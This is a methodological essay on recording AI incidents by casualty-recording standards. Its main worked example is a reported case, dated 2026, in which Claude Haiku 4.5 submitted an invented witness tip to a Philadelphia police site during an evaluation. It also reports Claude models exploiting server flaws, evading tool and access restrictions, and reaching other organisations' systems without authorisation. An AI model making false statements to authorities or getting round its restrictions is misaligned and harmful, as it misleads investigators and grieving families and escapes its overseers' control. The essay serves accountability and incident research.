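Other researchers now use incident records in the same way. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) sorts the aftermath of incidents in the AIAAIC repository into categories such as apologies, explanations, fines and criminal charges. Popchanovska and colleagues limit their own classification to responses visible in the media. This limit is necessary because a company that quietly compensated a victim would look as if it had done nothing.

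### Funders, hosts and causes

Monitors usually need advocates to turn their figures into policy, but advocacy gives opponents a reason to distrust the figures. Airwars states that its data informs its campaigning. Grut and Shah acknowledge support from the Open Society Foundations and the Bullitt Foundation. Singh noted that Stanford and NYU began their investigation after Reprieve, a British human rights group, approached them. The Long War Journal belongs to a Washington think tank, and New America is itself a think tank in Washington.

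These connections don't predict the numbers very well. The Long War Journal had the lowest civilian count for Pakistan, but for Yemen it counted more civilian deaths than New America. Critics of the strikes liked to quote the Bureau's figures, but the Bureau lowered its minimum for 2011 when its evidence changed.

Independence matters most where outsiders can't repeat the work. Stanford and NYU's report found that most of the articles behind New America's data relied on anonymous officials, and anyone could check this by opening the links. The report also used interviews with 69 victims, witnesses and relatives. Readers can't repeat those interviews, so they have more reason to ask who found the interviewees and whether that group was advocating a position.

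Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, which was the AI Incident Database's first sponsor. The database now asks the public for donations. McGregor is also working with the organisation Arcadia Impact on his advice to companies about incidents and liability. There is no sign that this has softened any record, but readers should know about both because the advisory work depends on companies' goodwill while the database publishes allegations against parts of the same industry.

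The OECD has a different conflict of interest, because it answers to governments, and governments deploy many of the systems that harm people. Richards and colleagues looked at incidents in the AI Incident Database where the developer and deployer were known and different. In 37 percent of them, a government institution had deployed the system and members of the public had suffered the harm. Software labels the entries in the OECD's monitor, so officials have less opportunity to soften a particular entry, but they still choose the software and its instructions.

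A tracker can also become skewed without pressure from a funder. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and suspected that the cluster partly reflected the interests of a few editors who had submitted many of the reports. The lead editor has made more than half of all submissions, so his choice of what to search for may affect the totals more than any donor does.

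## Recording one AI incident by a casualty recorder's standards

Casualty recorders have agreed on written standards so that their records depend less on who edits them. According to *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording*, by the British charity Every Casualty Counts, the first set grew out of a 2011 London conference where recorders asked whether groups with very different budgets and mandates could document deaths consistently. They spent four years on the text, with help from organizations including the Red Cross and the International Criminal Court, and the charity published it in November 2016. The charity's co-founders, Hamit Dardagan and John Sloboda, also belonged to Iraq Body Count.

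The UN human rights office (OHCHR) then wrote its own manual, *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019), which draws on ten years of UN counting in countries such as Afghanistan and Ukraine. It is stricter about corroboration than the earlier document, but the two otherwise set much the same standards.

| Requirement | For a casualty recorder | For an AI tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Explain how you gather and check information, and define your terms | The same, plus any AI models and prompts that sort entries |
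| Inclusion rules | State who counts as a casualty, and date any change to the rule | The same, with a rule for tests and near harm |
| Source evaluation | Ask how each source knows and what it wants | The same, though a company may hold the only evidence |
| Correction | Keep every entry open to new information | The same |
| Security of sources | Get informed consent, store identities safely and weigh the risk of publishing | Protect employees who leak documents and users who share private chats |
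| Care for victims | Name the dead where it is safe | Usually leave names out |

AI incident trackers can easily adopt casualty recorders' methods, inclusion rules and corrections. Every Casualty Counts' *Consistency in casualty recording* recommends a codebook that staff follow and outsiders can read, and the AIID's editorial guide already serves as one.

The minimum data need more adapting to fit AI incidents. OHCHR asks for the place, date and type of incident, the number of people killed or injured, the cause, the victims' status under the laws of war, and the alleged perpetrator. An AI incident may have no obvious place and no injured person. "Alleged perpetrator" needs to be split into at least two fields, developer and deployer. The record also needs more than one date, because months can pass before anyone outside the company hears of the event.

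OHCHR's verification standard would be hard to meet for AI incidents. OHCHR wants recorders to support each piece of information with two more independent sources, or one more if the original source is reliable and has first-hand knowledge. When only the company has logs, a tracker that applied this rule strictly would have to leave out much of what companies admit about their own systems. It is better to include these admissions and note that they come from a single source.

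Naming victims could do harm. Dardagan and Sloboda (2016) argue that we need to ask "who died" as well as how many people died, and many bereaved families want the dead acknowledged by name. But someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake probably would not want to be named. An AI tracker should publish a name only if the person or their family has already chosen to make it public.

Casualty recorders don't fully meet these standards. *Practitioner conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (Brealey, 2020) assessed four organisations, including Airwars. All four kept their entries open and had ways to avoid duplicates, but only two published their full methods, and none rated the reliability of its sources (Airwars' grades apply to events). The four already knew the standards and had agreed to take part, so other recorders may well do worse.

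### The tip on the police website

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and submitted the form. It had seen nobody, and the page didn't describe a suspect.

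These details come from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making "destructive" submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

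Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a secondary account that links to a local television station. The company told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The report doesn't name the organisations involved, but the police identified themselves in a statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) covered the same day.

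The police said they had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

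The Winnipeg Free Press and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette carried the Associated Press article, and a radio station carried ABC News's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026). An editor could easily attach seven or eight reports to the record. Every Casualty Counts' *Sources of information* advises recorders that useful evidence must originate from an identifiable person or organisation. By that test, the record has only two original sources, Anthropic and the police.

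### The record, field by field

In this record, an entry is "corroborated" if both original sources support it and "one source" if only one does. A certainty field suggested earlier, with "officially confirmed" as its top grade, would have hidden that difference.

| Field | Entry | Original source | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of event | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic and police | Corroborated |
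| Date the company found it | 28 September | Probably Anthropic, through the press | One source, second-hand |
| Date the company told the police | 7 October | Police | One source |
| Date of public disclosure | 9 October | Anthropic's report | Certain |
| Developer and deployer | Anthropic, for both | Anthropic | One source, an admission |
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | One source, an admission |
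| Setting | Evaluation on live websites | Anthropic | One source |
| AI's role | Invented the task, wrote the tip and submitted it | Anthropic | One source, an admission |
| Why the model did it | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Organisation affected | Philadelphia Police Department | Police | One source, speaking for itself |
| Actual harm | A false entry in the tip records; no known effect on an investigation | Police | One source |
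| Near harm | Detectives might have followed a false lead | The editor's judgement | Inferred |
| Objection | The police call the delay "unacceptable" | Police | Reported |
| Corrections | None so far; accounts differ on the spam label | Press | Open |

The police records are valuable because they are separate from Anthropic's logs. Anthropic told the police what to look for, but the police found the entry in their own system. The entry corroborates that somebody sent a false tip on 18 July, but it doesn't show that a language model wrote the tip or what instructions the model had. Anthropic's word is good evidence that its model was responsible, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. It is weaker evidence for claims that help the company, such as its statement that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

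The police have interests too. They want to deter other companies from sending them false information, and a complaint about Anthropic's delay keeps attention away from a website that accepted a tip from software. There's no sign that these interests affected the facts they gave.

The entry for "why the model did it" should stay "unknown" for now. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't obviously fit the Philadelphia incident, where nothing seems to have blocked the model. Novaknown's headline suggests that the model disobeyed an order. An invented witness statement could count as "destructive", but the instruction was ambiguous at best.

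Recording the dates separately makes the police complaint easier to assess. If the 28 September date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. A law requiring companies to notify the affected organisation within 72 hours of discovery would have meant the police heard only six days sooner. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring of its tests to eliminate the ten weeks before discovery.

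The disagreement over the spam label is small but belongs in the record. The Associated Press reported that the tip itself was labeled spam and never reached the police. According to Novaknown, the tip entered police records and the email announcing it went to spam. Both accounts could be true, but if an email did arrive, an officer checking the spam folder might have opened it, so the tip came closer to causing harm.

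A tracker could settle such points by following up routinely. The Aid Worker Security Database, which records attacks on aid workers, labels its newest entries provisional and checks incidents with the relevant agencies every quarter. In the Philadelphia case, an editor could ask the police exactly what the filter had stopped, and ask Anthropic how many test runs it had checked for similar submissions. The editor should also save dated copies of Anthropic's report, since the page's metadata shows that it was modified on 10 October, the day after publication.

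The questions and any answers would go into a log of official responses. The log would begin with Anthropic's notice to the police on 7 October, followed by its public report and the police statement. It would also include Anthropic's promised changes. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic said it would keep access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, so the log needs a later entry recording when access returns and what evidence the company gives that the monitoring works.

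The record should leave out the murder victim's name, the street and any link to the case page. None of them helps a reader understand what the AI did, and a relative searching for the victim's name shouldn't come across this story through an AI tracker.

### Does a test on a real website count?

Mengesha and colleagues excluded safety tests from their count of self-harm cases, which makes sense when researchers write the messages and no real user is at risk. The Philadelphia test is different because its output went to a police force that hadn't agreed to take part. A tracker should consider who a test affected, whatever the developer called it. The tip therefore belongs in the database, with its setting recorded as "evaluation" so that anyone studying products that customers use can filter it out.

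It also helps to record whether contact with the outside world was planned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so preventing a repeat would mean fixing the configuration. In the Philadelphia test, real web pages were part of the design, so preventing a repeat would mean changing the task or its instructions.

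### Is a tip in the spam folder near harm?

The AIID counts an event as near harm only when something outside the AI system prevented the harm. The spam filter wasn't part of Claude or of Anthropic's test, so the tip qualifies. The filter was probably not designed to recognise invented witnesses, and a slightly different message might have got through.

What would have happened next is harder to judge. The tip was vague, and an experienced detective might have quickly discarded it. At worst, police could have spent days on it, questioned an innocent person or raised a family's hopes. "Near harm, inferred, probably minor" is a fair description. Under the OECD's definitions, the event would be a hazard, unless the false record and the time police spent finding it count as harm.

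Anthropic and the police could both accept that description and still disagree about how serious the event was. Anthropic judged it by its consequences, which were slight. The police seem to have been more concerned that a company's software put false evidence into a murder file system and that nobody told them for 81 days. A single severity score can't represent both views, which is a good reason to record the objection separately.

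### One disclosure, several events

Anthropic's report groups its cases into four categories:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

An editor could record one incident for the whole report, four for the categories, or one for each event. A single entry would make the police tip very hard to find, and the categories are only Anthropic's way of organising the report. The AIID's rule for campaigns doesn't fit, because the cases had no common target or purpose. So each event should have its own record, with a shared field that names the report.

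The Associated Press mentions another case in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A record of this case would have "unknown" in several fields, including the name of the site. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Under the casualty recorders' principle of "do no harm", a tracker shouldn't try to identify them while those weaknesses may remain.

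The cybersecurity cases show that the total depends on what is counted and how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of the four incidents involved four runs against the same company's website. Counting runs instead of incidents would give a total of at least seven.

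Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases of "similar or worse severity", which did not rule out milder ones. Nineteen days later, if Novaknown's date is right, Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, which it considers much less severe. A tracker that summarised the September result as "no further incidents" would have had to correct that summary within a month.

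### The entry under each of the four approaches

| Approach | Would the tip go in? | What the entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| Record every credible report | Yes, as soon as Anthropic published its report | One event with near harm, labelled as inferred |
| Count only confirmed events | Yes, if the test is two original sources for the false tip | One event, but no confirmed injury or loss |
| Estimate what is missing | Only as one observation | Part of a rate, once the number of test runs is known |
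| Compel disclosure | Only if the law covered near harm during tests | An official filing, which might not be public |

If an AI tracker gave Airwars' "confirmed" grade to any event that a company admits, the Philadelphia tip would rank above a death that a family blames on a chatbot when the company disputes the claim. The grade would be correct about responsibility, but readers could easily mistake it for a measure of importance.

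A strict tracker would have to decide which claim needs two sources. The false tip has two, but the claim that Claude wrote it has only one. A tracker that applied OHCHR's test to every field would therefore list the tip's authorship as unconfirmed, even though the developer has admitted that Claude wrote it. A sensible exception would accept a company's admission about its own system but not its denial.

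One false tip is not enough to estimate how often they occur. A researcher would also need to know how many pages the model visited, how many had forms, and how many of the transcripts Anthropic had searched. One false tip in a hundred visits to pages with forms would be alarming, while one in ten million might not be.

Whether a compulsory disclosure rule would have covered this incident depends on what triggers the rule. The state laws on frontier AI probably wouldn't have covered a false tip that nobody read, but a duty to notify any outside organisation that a test affects would have.

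A reader of the finished record could reasonably conclude that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false evidence to a police site under loose instructions, and that Anthropic's monitoring missed it for weeks. The record wouldn't show how often this happens, whether the model understood it was deceiving anyone, or whether Anthropic's models behave worse than other companies'. A company that never searches its logs would have no such entry, so ranking developers by number of incidents could make those that search hardest and publish most look worse.

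### What the CSET and OECD templates would capture

CSET's proposed components for mandatory reports cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. The OECD's 29 fields are similar, with sections on the data, the model and its task. Both improve on a record modelled on casualty work in one respect, which is that they include technical detail. For Philadelphia, that would mean the model's exact instructions, the tools it could use and whether anything was monitoring the run. Another developer would need this information to avoid the same mistake, and most of it can come only from Anthropic.

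But a template designed for one reporter doesn't have much room for disagreement. Anthropic could fill in either form accurately and describe the impact as minimal. A reader wouldn't necessarily learn that the police objected, that two accounts of the spam label exist, or that nearly everything about the model's behaviour comes from its developer. Casualty practice adds four things that would fix this:

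- the original source of each important claim, and that source's interests;
- a level of certainty for each field;
- a dated log of requests, official responses and objections;
- a history of corrections.

OHCHR's database works partly in this way. For each casualty, it stores the sources and level of verification, any statements by a party taking responsibility, and when and with whom staff have shared information.

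There is little evidence on how long these fields would take to fill in. Brealey doesn't give hours per record, but the four organisations generally felt that publishing everything the standards recommend would be a poor use of staff time. Smaller teams also struggled to divide up the work or have several people review it.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra work would be manageable but significant. The AIID adds about one incident a day. If filling in the extra fields took 30 minutes per incident, it would take about 180 hours a year. A ten-minute follow-up on each incident three months later would add about 60 hours, for a total of about six working weeks. Both per-incident times are guesses, and a disputed death could take days.

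Editors could save much of that time by recording certainty only for AI's role and the harm, and by keeping a full log only for deaths, serious injuries and disputed cases. The Philadelphia tip would still get a full log because the police objected. OHCHR recommends that a new recorder keep its data internal during a trial period while it tests its methods. An AI tracker could use such a trial to time its editors on 50 records before committing to fill in the new fields for every incident.
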